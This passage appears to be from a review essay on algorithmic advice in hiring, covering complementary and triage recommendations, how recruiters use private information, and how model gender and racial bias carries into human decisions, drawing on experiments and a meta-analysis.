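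McLaughlin and Spiess generalise this by asking what a person would decide about each applicant after a "hire" recommendation, after a "reject" recommendation, and after none. They assume that a recommendation never pushes people towards the opposite decision. Two facts then determine what the person decides about each applicant. The *active decision* is what they would decide without a recommendation, and *compliance* is whether they would adopt whatever the algorithm recommended. The person follows the recommendation if there is one and they comply, and otherwise makes their active decision.

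The value of a set of recommendations is therefore

value of the active decisions + gain from rejections that "hire" advice reverses + gain from hires that "reject" advice reverses

A recommendation adds nothing if it matches the decision the human would have made anyway, even if it is accurate. Ordinary training rewards a model as much for these recommendations as for ones that change the decision.

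The same value also splits into two effects. The *triage effect* is the result if people follow every recommendation and otherwise decide as they would unaided. The *response effect* is the change caused by how people actually behave, including when they override a recommendation or decide differently because the algorithm made none. A designer can estimate the triage effect from past decisions if the outcomes are known, but the response effect depends on how people react to advice they haven't yet seen.

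### Less accurate advice, better decisions

The table gives the results in percentages. The two effects and the ceilings are calculated from the paper's figures. Each ceiling is the accuracy of a perfectly rational subject who knows the role, sees the recommendation and understands how the algorithm produces it.

| Group | Triage effect | Response effect | Actual accuracy | Standard error | Ceiling |
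|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 69.5 | 0.7 | 76 |
| Predictive | 76.0 | +0.2 | 76.2 | 0.5 | 84 |
| Complementary | 72.0 | +9.6 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 92 |
| Triage | 74.6 | +4.2 | 78.8 | 0.8 | 92 |
| Complementary Triage | 70.6 | +9.5 | 80.1 | 1.1 | 96 |

Predictive advice improved human decisions but only matched the algorithm. The other three kinds of advice all achieved complementarity, with differences statistically significant at the 5% level. Complementary advice did best, though its lead over Complementary Triage could be due to chance.

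The overrides explain the difference. Subjects overrode 19.7% of Predictive recommendations, and almost exactly half of those overrides were right. They overrode 25.6% of Complementary recommendations, and about 69% of those overrides were right. The Complementary advice was wrong more often, but mostly in cases where subjects could recognize the error. For example, it recommended rejecting four engineers, although subjects knew that every engineer was suitable.

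Even so, every group fell well short of its ceiling, the best result an ideal user could get from the same advice. Amin and colleagues prove that the effect of an AI system's advice equals the most an ideal user could gain from it, minus a penalty for using it badly. Complementary Triage had the highest ceiling, but its subjects fell 16 points below it, compared with 10 for Complementary. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that overly complex recommendations lead to worse decisions. Subjects were also inconsistent without advice. They seemed to hire applicants for each role at about the rate at which applicants for that role were suitable. If 60% of sales applicants are suitable, hiring a random 60% of them gives 52% accuracy, while hiring them all gives 60%.

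The type E example is probably not the whole explanation for the results. The group most accurate on type E applicants was one advised to hire them. Changing the advice for type E also changed what "hire" meant for everyone else. Under Predictive advice, "hire" was right for six of the eight sales applicants who received it. Under Complementary advice, it was right for all six who received it, and "reject" was right for the other four. A subject who understood this could follow the advice for every sales applicant without making a mistake.

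### What the experiment built in

The experiment's designers ensured that the person had useful private information. They made the role exactly as valuable as the type and told subjects how the two combined. The no-free-lunch theorem was not an obstacle because the designers knew how both parties' information related to the truth, but an employer rarely knows any of this.

The private information was also easy to record. An algorithm that knew both role and type would have made all 25 decisions correctly, far better than any of the hybrids. An employer in this position should have the recruiter enter the role into the system. Designing recommendations around private information makes sense only when the recruiter can't easily record it, or when the model couldn't learn how to use it.

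Understanding the algorithm also mattered a lot. About 35% of the people who started the survey failed an initial comprehension question and could not continue. Of the 961 subjects who then received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong. This group did not achieve complementarity with any kind of advice, although they did as well as the others with Predictive advice. People who answer such questions correctly may be more careful in general, so the comparison doesn't prove that better training would help. But a recruiter who doesn't know that the advice leaves out engineers could reasonably follow a "reject" recommendation and turn down a good engineer.

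The algorithm was not very strong either. Subjects overrode about 63% of wrong Complementary recommendations and 11% of right ones, so they were 5.7 times as likely to override the wrong ones, compared with about 1.3 times in the biography experiment. With a model that is 85% accurate, though, overriding at a ratio of 5.7 would correct only about as many errors as it introduced. To improve on a model that strong, recruiters would need better private information than these subjects had, or would have to use it more selectively.

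### What a recruiter may know

In McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, a manager talking to an applicant might learn about the applicant's prior relationship with an employee or interest in areas where the company plans to expand. Recruiters may also know more about the job than is in the advertisement. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a workshop where 30 recruiters, human resources professionals and policy makers explained that recruiters often go back to the business to clarify what it wants and refine their criteria as they speak to candidates. A model that scores applicants against the original specification would not account for these changes.

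Some private information does predict how people will work. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) tested referrals on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace. They hired experienced workers in the Philippines, asked them to refer others, and also invited a random sample of people without referrals. They then hired everyone who applied at $3 an hour or less. This avoids the selective labels problem, because no employer had filtered the applicants by apparent quality.

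Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered both groups another job through a firm with no visible connection to the first firm or the referrers. Among those who accepted, referred workers submitted 76% of their daily tasks and the others about 66%. At the end, 82% of the referred workers applied to continue, compared with 62% of the others. After adjusting for what employers could see on the résumés, the gaps were 10 and 12 points, though these were less certain statistically. Accuracy on the tasks didn't differ significantly. Referrals seem to provide information about diligence that résumés leave out, at least in short, low-paid online jobs.

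But an employer can put a referral in a database too. Impressions from conversation are a stronger argument for a human decision-maker, though their value depends heavily on how the recruiter gets them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate that ratings from structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Structured interviews had the highest average correlation of all the selection methods they compared, although the correlations for both kinds of interview varied considerably between settings. A recruiter who has had a friendly chat with each applicant may therefore have learned much less than they think about who would do the job well.

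People also lose information when they combine it in their heads. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared expert judgement with formulas that combined data about candidates. The formulas predicted better, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. For job performance the improvement was more than 50%, according to the abstract as quoted on the blog Decision Science News. Human judgement is still useful, as *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2014) found across 39 studies that assessors' overall recommendations were useful predictors. But the 2013 comparison suggests having the recruiter conduct and score the interview, then letting a formula combine that score with the other data about the candidate.

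Language models may soon share the work of interviewing with recruiters. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested structured interviews conducted by a language model. Candidates shortlisted with the help of these interviews passed a final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The human interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. The estimates are imprecise, and at least one of the researchers works at micro1, the firm that sells the system. Passing an interview also doesn't guarantee good job performance, but the experiment undermines the assumption that only a person can learn from talking to a candidate.

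### Testing for private information and using it

An employer can look for signs that a recruiter has useful private information by checking whether the recruiter's decisions still predict outcomes among applicants for whom the model has the same data. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied a test of this kind to college advising at Georgia State University, where advisers used software that flagged struggling students. Five kinds of intervention were related to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

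Passing this test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, since an intervention can change a student's results. The same problem arises in hiring if managers give more support to people they chose. The expertise test is still worth running, because a manager who overrides a job test may have useful information or may just prefer people they get on with.

Even people who have good private information tend to use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they had information it lacked. This increased their errors by 20% to 61%. Showing participants which information the algorithm used reduced the error by 25% in another experiment, and teaching them to depart from its forecast only because of private information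 reduced it by 34%.

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) suggest asking people only how much their private information should change the algorithm's prediction, instead of asking for a complete forecast. The narrower question avoids most of the random errors people make when they process information the algorithm already has. In hiring, the form might ask, "What do you know about this applicant that isn't in the file, and how much should it change the score?" A recruiter with nothing to add would leave the score unchanged.

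### When the algorithm gives no advice

Triage assumes that people decide as usual when the algorithm gives no advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested selective advice with 1,096 online participants, who estimated how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. After each estimate, a program decided whether to show the participant the algorithm's estimate. The program was trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the participant, and its predictions were correct 74% of the time.

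| Advice | Quadratic score | Share of advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| At times the program chose | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when the algorithm really was closer | 0.825 | 72% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | – |

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. Participants scored higher with well-timed advice than with constant advice, but lower than the algorithm alone. They beat the algorithm on another score, 1 minus the unsquared error. The quadratic score is the better guide because it rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. Perfectly timed advice would have produced complementarity on both scores, but timing it perfectly requires already knowing the answer.

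Participants accepted advice far more often when they received it only occasionally, even at random times. Employers could use this to get recruiters to follow a good model more often. But if the model makes mistakes that recruiters could catch, accepting its advice more readily could be harmful.

Selective advice also changed the kind of mistake that people made. In Noti and Chen's study, participants who got selective advice were less likely than those who always got advice to wrongly predict that a defendant would break the terms, but they missed 51% of the defendants who did, compared with 42%. Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a similar problem with clinicians. Withholding inaccurate predictions partly protected their accuracy, but when they saw that the system was abstaining, they failed to treat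 more of the patients who needed treatment. If withholding advice made recruiters more likely to reject people, the employer probably wouldn't notice because of the selective labels problem.

People might instead choose when to see advice. In two user studies for *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), a learned policy sometimes led to better decisions than letting participants choose, but the advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people follow advice less closely when it arrives automatically than when they ask for it.

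### Training a recommender on human mistakes

Designers usually train a model to minimise its own errors. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes training it to minimise errors in the final decision, which the person makes by combining the model's recommendation with their own judgement. This requires predicting how the person will respond, which is hard before anyone has used the model.

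McLaughlin and Spiess propose a method that starts with data on unaided decisions. Their algorithm looks for kinds of applicants that people often misjudge in the same way, then recommends the opposite decision for them. If it finds too few mistakes to justify a recommendation, it gives none. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result under certain assumptions, including that people's own decisions get no worse when the algorithm is introduced.

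The number of mistakes needed depends on κ (kappa), the assumed minimum ratio of how often people comply when their own decision would have been wrong to how often they comply when it would have been right. If κ is 1, people may follow bad advice as readily as good advice. A larger κ means they follow advice more selectively.

Type E shows why κ matters. For every 100 type E applicants, the Control subjects hired about 67, of whom 24 were unsuitable, and rejected about 33, of whom 17 were suitable. "Reject" advice could therefore correct 24 decisions but spoil 43, while "hire" advice could correct 17 and spoil 16. "Hire" is safer if people comply indiscriminately, but "reject" is better if they comply mostly when they would have been wrong, because it has more mistakes to correct. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the better advice changes from "hire" to "reject" when κ is about 4.

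Using the Control data alone, the method produces the Predictive recommendations when κ is between about 1.3 and 4, and the more successful Complementary ones when κ is higher. The Control data contain nothing about compliance, so a designer would have to guess κ. A wrong guess could mean merely matching the algorithm instead of achieving complementarity.

The method also requires data on what recruiters decided without help and which applicants were suitable, including the ones they rejected. It could learn when to recommend rejection from an employer's files, but because of the selective labels problem it couldn't learn when to recommend hiring without further assumptions or an experiment. Hiring every applicant who meets a basic standard, as Pallais and Sands did, would provide the missing outcomes, but few employers could afford this outside short, cheap jobs. A firm whose recruiters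 have used a model for years may also have no recent unaided decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess also propose assigning applicants at random to several sets of recommendations and comparing the results. If the employer counts a rejection as neither a gain nor a loss, it needs outcomes only for the people it hires. For each kind of applicant, it keeps the recommendation that worked best. This assumes that hiring managers respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever the algorithm recommends for other applicants.

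That assumption probably fails in their own experiment. Picking the best recommendation for each personality type gives exactly the Triage recommendations. If the assumption held, Triage subjects should have been at least as accurate as every other group, but they were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for subjects given Complementary advice. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An employer would be safer adopting the whole set of recommendations that performed best. Finding that set could take a long time, since McLaughlin and Spiess had about 6,000 decisions for each kind of advice and knew the right answer to every one.

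## How a model's bias passes into human decisions

An employer that chooses between models by accuracy alone may pick one that leads its recruiters to treat suitable women and men less equally. In the biography-screening experiment, people were most accurate with the bag-of-words model, and their decisions with it also had the widest gender gaps on average.

### Gender gaps in the biography experiment

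In each task, Peng and colleagues compared how often people and models found 400 suitable women and 400 suitable men. The table gives the gender gap in the true positive rate (TPR) in percentage points. Positive gaps favour women, negative gaps favour men, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 1% level.

| Occupation sought | Human-only | Human + random | Neural network alone | Human + neural network | Bag-of-words alone | Human + bag-of-words |
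|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −2 | −2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Paralegal | +9* | +7 | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* |
| Physician | −2 | 0 | +9* | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −13* | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Professor | +2 | 0 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

In the surgeon task, bag-of-words made people 13 points more accurate, but the gap in favour of men grew from a non-significant 6 points to 16, the same as the model's own gap. Combining these gaps with the accuracy figures shows that unaided participants selected about 58% of the female surgeons and 64% of the male ones. With bag-of-words, they selected about 66% of the women and 82% of the men, so men gained more than twice as much as women.

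With the neural network, participants selected about 67% of the female surgeons and 70% of the male ones. They therefore selected women at about the same rate with either model, and essentially all the extra accuracy of the bag-of-words hybrid came from selecting more of the men.

If people behave like the random follower from earlier sections, following a model on a share d of cases whatever the candidate's gender, then

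hybrid gap = d × model's gap + (1 − d) × human gap

With d estimated from the accuracy figures, the formula predicts bag-of-words gaps of about −12 for surgeons, +17 for paralegals and +6 for teachers. The actual gaps were −16, +15 and +7. People seem to have taken on the model's bias along with its accuracy, as one would expect if they could hardly tell which recommendations were wrong.

With the neural network, the gaps were smaller than the formula predicts. The significant human gaps in favour of female paralegals and teachers shrank to 3 and 2 points, which were not significant. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model being unbiased, but their table shows significant gaps for the network in three tasks. Its gap for paralegals was larger than the human one, so simply following the network can't have removed the human bias.

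Chance may partly explain the fall from 9 points to 3. With 400 women and 400 men, the standard error is roughly 3.5 points for a human gap and about 5 for a change between two conditions, so a fall of this size could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two hybrids is more convincing, at 13 points for surgeons and 12 for paralegals.

The results with the random adviser are another reason for caution. Its coin flips had no significant gender gap, yet the decisions of people who saw them had a significant 13-point gap in favour of male surgeons, while the gap for teachers shrank to 3 points. Peng and colleagues wonder whether opaque advice makes people reflect more on their own choices, since random advice and the neural network both seemed to reduce some gaps. The surgeon result doesn't fit that idea. In any case, they recommend asking people to justify their decisions rather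 than choosing a model because it is hard to understand.

### Advisers with built-in racial preferences

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) simulated the AI so they could control its bias directly. Their 528 US participants completed 1,526 usable résumé-screening scenarios for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

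Participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Four were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships of student and cultural groups signalled race. The researchers had asked other people to rate the work histories and used the ones with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the analysis left out any scenario in which a participant chose him, so in every remaining scenario the participant chose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

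Each participant completed one scenario without advice, then three with it. A neutral adviser recommended one candidate from each group. A severely biased adviser recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased adviser favoured either White candidates or the other group, at the same rate as three real language models favoured White candidates in a simulation with the same work histories. The table shows how often the advisers and the participants favoured the White candidates.

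| Advice | High-status jobs: adviser | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: adviser | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
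| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants showed no significant preference without advice or with neutral advice. They reproduced a moderately biased adviser's preferences almost exactly, and went against a severely biased adviser in only 9% to 15% of scenarios. Of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and no or neutral advice, 13 were statistically significant, and the other three all involved moderate bias.

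The 90% figure is the share of scenarios in which participants chose both White candidates and one other candidate, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. Each White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each of the others about 55%, a very large difference between equally qualified people. Without advice, every candidate had about a 75% chance.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. A participant who couldn't separate four good résumés might reasonably have used the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment therefore probably tested people in conditions that made them more likely to adopt the model's bias. Real recruiters do face near-ties, though, and a model that always favours the same group in those cases can exclude many people without any single decision looking wrong.

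Participants who called the advice unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. When severe bias matched common stereotypes, with the advice favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status ones, their choices changed by 4% on average. When severe bias ran against those stereotypes, their choices changed by 49%. Perhaps they recognised the familiar bias and discounted it. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the advice after finishing the task.

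Wilson and colleagues also tested whether an implicit association test helps. This sorting task uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with status. Participants who took it before screening résumés selected candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards.

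The interaction between the test's timing and job status was significant, but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was. The effect also didn't vary significantly with the kind of advice (p = 0.62). The test may have shifted people's choices in general, but there is no good evidence that it helped them resist a biased model. Their test scores didn't predict their decisions either, so any benefit may have come from being reminded about stereotypes.

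### Manual search and AI matching on a Danish job site

A study of real recruitment seems to point the other way. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, an algorithm recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could check these recommendations before searching the CV database, or skip them and only search. Recruiters contacted about 23 candidates per job on average. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

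The fairness measure is the share of women's available CVs that were selected divided by the share of men's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 means a woman's CV was 80% as likely as a man's to be selected. To represent the algorithm alone, Kaya and Bogers took its top recommendations for each job, up to the number of candidates the recruiter contacted.

| Candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
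|---|---|
| Algorithm's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted after manual search only | 0.813 |
| Contacted when the recruiter checked the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – of these, chosen from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The combination was closer to parity than either manual search or the algorithm, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that it is more than the sum of its parts. The difference between the combination and manual search was statistically significant. Their text gives it as 0.063, but the averages in their table imply 0.041. (The figure of 0.063 is correct for a different comparison, between manual search alone and searches made after checking the recommendations.)

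A difference that small could easily come from the choice of jobs, which were not randomly assigned to the two ways of working. Recruiters decided for each job whether to check the recommendations, often based on its industry and how hard it looked. The ratio also varies by industry. Among the most gender-skewed job categories, it ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care.

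The choice of jobs seems to have mattered. The algorithm made recommendations even for jobs where recruiters skipped them, so its lists can be compared between checked and skipped jobs. Its full lists had a ratio of 0.659 for the checked jobs and 0.642 for all jobs, which implies about 0.61 for the skipped jobs. The algorithm was therefore nearly 0.05 closer to parity on the checked jobs. That gap is about as large as the combination's whole advantage over manual search, so the study gives little reason to think that seeing recommendations made recruiters fairer.

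Comparing the algorithm with recruiters on the same jobs avoids this problem. On jobs where recruiters checked the recommendations, the algorithm's top choices had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Recruiters therefore moved the results towards parity, both by choosing among the recommendations and by finding other people.

The recruiters may not have been correcting bias on purpose, since they couldn't see candidates' gender. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned old biases from a time when recruiters did see names and photos. If so, hiding names and photos may have helped more than any care recruiters took with the algorithm.

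The ratio also differs from the gender gap in TPR because it doesn't account for who was suitable. If women with CVs in the database are less often qualified for the jobs on offer, a fair process could have a ratio below 1. Jobindex has no data on whom employers hired, but it does have data on how candidates responded. Jobs with ratios more favourable to women had very slightly higher rates of positive responses, so reaching more women didn't seem to mean contacting less interested candidates.

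### Why the results differ

The Danish recruiters had far more freedom than the participants in the two experiments, because they could ignore the list and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose three of five candidates, four of whom were about equally good, so the adviser's preference was often the only obvious difference between them. The biography experiment falls somewhere in between, because it had right answers but participants had little ability to find them.

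The size of the model's bias matters too, as does how often people follow the model.

People may also follow advice more readily for one group than another. *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that high AI scores improved evaluations of male candidates more than those of female candidates. Then even an unbiased model can create a gap. Suppose recruiters alone find 60% of suitable women and men, and the model finds 85% of both. If recruiters follow the model for 40% of men and 20% of women, they will find 70% of the suitable men and 65% of the suitable women.

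The effect doesn't always help the group the model recommends. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, a study of hiring in Germany, found that participants were less likely to select foreign-race candidates when the AI recommended them, and attributed this to aversion to the algorithm.

Bias is also hard to see in a single decision. In the surgeon task, the bag-of-words model missed about 26% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men. This is roughly one extra woman missed for every three slates, but each participant saw only one. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), an online experiment with 260 people, about 60% did not notice that the hiring advice was biased. According to Wilson and colleagues' account of that experiment, people who notice the bias seem to rely on the advice less.

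However, warning people about a model's bias is not enough. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done in an adding task or how much the applicant had repaid in a lending game. Some worked alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The instructions warned that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination.

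The professionals followed both AIs equally often, but neither closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without advice, they favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women.

Relying lightly on the AI therefore reversed the direction of the gender bias without improving people's choices. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, yet those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

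Kaya and Bogers favour deliberation as the explanation. When recruiters searched without recommendations, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates they saw in the search results, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this to mean that closer attention produces fairer choices. Alternatively, search results may favour men, and recruiters' later criteria may partly undo this, however long they take. Randomly giving recruiters different amounts of time would help distinguish these explanations. For comparison, participants in both experiments had roughly a minute per qualified candidate or profile.

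### Does human review correct a biased model?

The best evidence that human review can reduce a model's bias comes from the Danish recruiters, who contacted a more balanced set of candidates than the algorithm would have for the same jobs. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study also resisted severe bias a little. But people adopted bias from the moderately biased advisers, from the bag-of-words model and, despite a warning, from the generic AI. The claim that a human will catch a model's bias is therefore wrong in general, though it is more plausible when reviewers can find candidates the model left out and have good grounds of their own for choosing between them.

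Reviewers also need to know what to correct. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, but that a system's provider and the employer using it may disagree about what counts as fair hiring. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants asked for better guidance on when to override. In follow-up interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a reviewer may notice discrimination and still let it through. They also overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so review can add bias as well as remove it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

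Correcting a model's bias before managers see its shortlist doesn't guarantee a fair result. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that gender-balanced shortlists don't necessarily lead to more diverse hires, even when managers have no gender bias. The more closely the algorithm's criteria match the manager's, the less diverse the hires are. If balancing the shortlist adds women whom the algorithm ranked lower, a manager with similar criteria will tend to rank them lower too.

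Since bias shows up across many decisions, an employer can look for it in the whole set and then send particular cases to a reviewer. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked decisions by how much bias an auditing method estimated in each. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers picked decisions at random. Finding these candidates helps them only if the reviewer then decides differently from the model, so an employer should measure the gender gap again after the review, using the final decisions.

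## What pooled studies of human–AI decisions show

Each hiring experiment tested a few models on one task, so its results might come from an unusual task or model. Vaccaro and colleagues made the same comparisons across many tasks, such as classifying images and predicting house prices. From 5,126 papers, they kept 74 that gave figures for the human alone, the model alone and the hybrid. These papers cover 370 results from 106 experiments between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, they found lift but no complementarity. Hybrids did worse than the model alone when the model was more accurate than the human, as it was in the biography experiment and for Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% model.

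### Different tasks on one scale

One experiment may report the percentage of right answers and another the average error in dollars. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

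J, a factor slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overstate differences. With 20 people in each group, it lowers g by about 2%.

Suppose recruiters' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a model raises their average accuracy from 60% to 65%, g is about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same rise gives a g of about 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

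The table gives the pooled results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Results | Hybrid compared with the human alone | Hybrid compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Model stronger than human | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Human stronger than model | about 0.46 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

In the last row, the human is the better of the two, so both columns make the same comparison.

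People gained most from models that were stronger than they were, but they still did not match those models. If the standard deviation were 10 points, they would gain 7.4 points and finish 5.4 points behind the model, closing about 58% of the gap. The 58% is rough because it combines two separate averages. It is close to the 55% closed with the bag-of-words model in the biography experiment and well above the 30% closed with the neural network.

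Results varied widely between experiments. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between studies instead of chance. It was 97.7% for the comparison between human–AI combinations and the better of the human or AI alone. A rough calculation from the published standard error suggests that more than a third of experiments like these would show complementarity, even though the average effect is negative. An employer therefore can't infer the effect of its own system from the average. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro warns that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

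The kind of task explains some of the variation. Hybrids trailed the better party by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but led by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The second average comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Screening applicants is a choice between options, so the negative figure applies. A recruiter who drafts a job advertisement with a language model may do better.

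Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the model only the parts of a decision that it does better. In more than 95% of the hybrids they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the model's output. Only three experiments divided a task into parts in advance. The four effect sizes from those experiments averaged 0.22, which could be due to chance.

### Do stronger people know better when to trust a model?

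Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a model at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. They illustrate this with a study in which people did different tasks using the same interface and a model that was 73% accurate.

| Task | Human-only | Model-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

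The hotel-review result is what one would expect if people couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. A person who followed the model on a random 78% of reviews and decided the others alone would also reach 69% accuracy. In the bird task, following the model at random could never produce more than 81% accuracy, so people must have had some ability to choose between their own answer and the model's.

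But the difference in relative strength could produce complementarity in one task and a shortfall in the other even if people were equally good at choosing in both. Suppose that people's errors are independent of the model's, and that people always keep an answer the model agrees with. They switch to the model's answer half the time when only the model is right, and 20% of the time when only they are right. With the accuracies in the table, they would then be 68.5% accurate on hotel reviews, below the model's 73%, and 83.6% accurate on birds, higher than either people or the model alone. Leaning towards their own answers favours the more accurate party on birds but the less accurate one on reviews.

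These habits almost exactly reproduce the real result for hotel reviews, but not the 90% for birds. Under the same assumptions about errors and agreement, people classifying birds settled about 86% of their disagreements with the model correctly, compared with 61% if they had always sided with the stronger party. People judging reviews settled about 60% correctly, compared with 69%. The people classifying birds therefore seem to have been better at choosing, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but the pooled pattern could arise without that difference.

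The task, rather than people's skill, could also explain the difference. People can perhaps check a suggested species against the bird's markings, while a fake review may contain nothing to check. Some participants also saw descriptions of the model's accuracy on that type of case, which may have been more useful for birds.

### One task, users of different skill

A fairer test compares stronger and weaker people on the same task. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch video clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The participants judged 40 clips alone, practised on 40 with a simulated AI assistant and feedback, and then judged another 40 with the assistant but no feedback. The assistant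 was always 75% accurate. The researchers grouped participants by how accurate they were without the assistant.

| Group | People | Human-only | Model-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 75% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 75% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 75% | 88% |

The weakest participants gained the most, and 15 of the 16 improved, but as a group they were still significantly less accurate than the assistant. In the middle group, 20 people improved and 11 got worse.

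The strongest participants gained nothing on average. They knew enough to avoid being misled by a weaker assistant, but they didn't benefit when it was right. If their errors were independent of the assistant's, at least one of them was right about 97% of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. This is evidence against the idea that stronger people generally achieve complementarity, though nine people are too few to settle it. The grouping may also hide a small gain, because people who happened to do well on the 40 solo clips were more likely to end up in the top group. Its members had scored only 83% in an earlier practice round.

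Inkpen and colleagues also varied the kind of mistakes the assistant made. One version recognised 95% of stalled vessels but only 55% of flowing ones. Another did the reverse, and a third recognised 75% of each. Participants alone recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so the first version compensated for their weakness at finding stalls. They could also often spot its false alarms.

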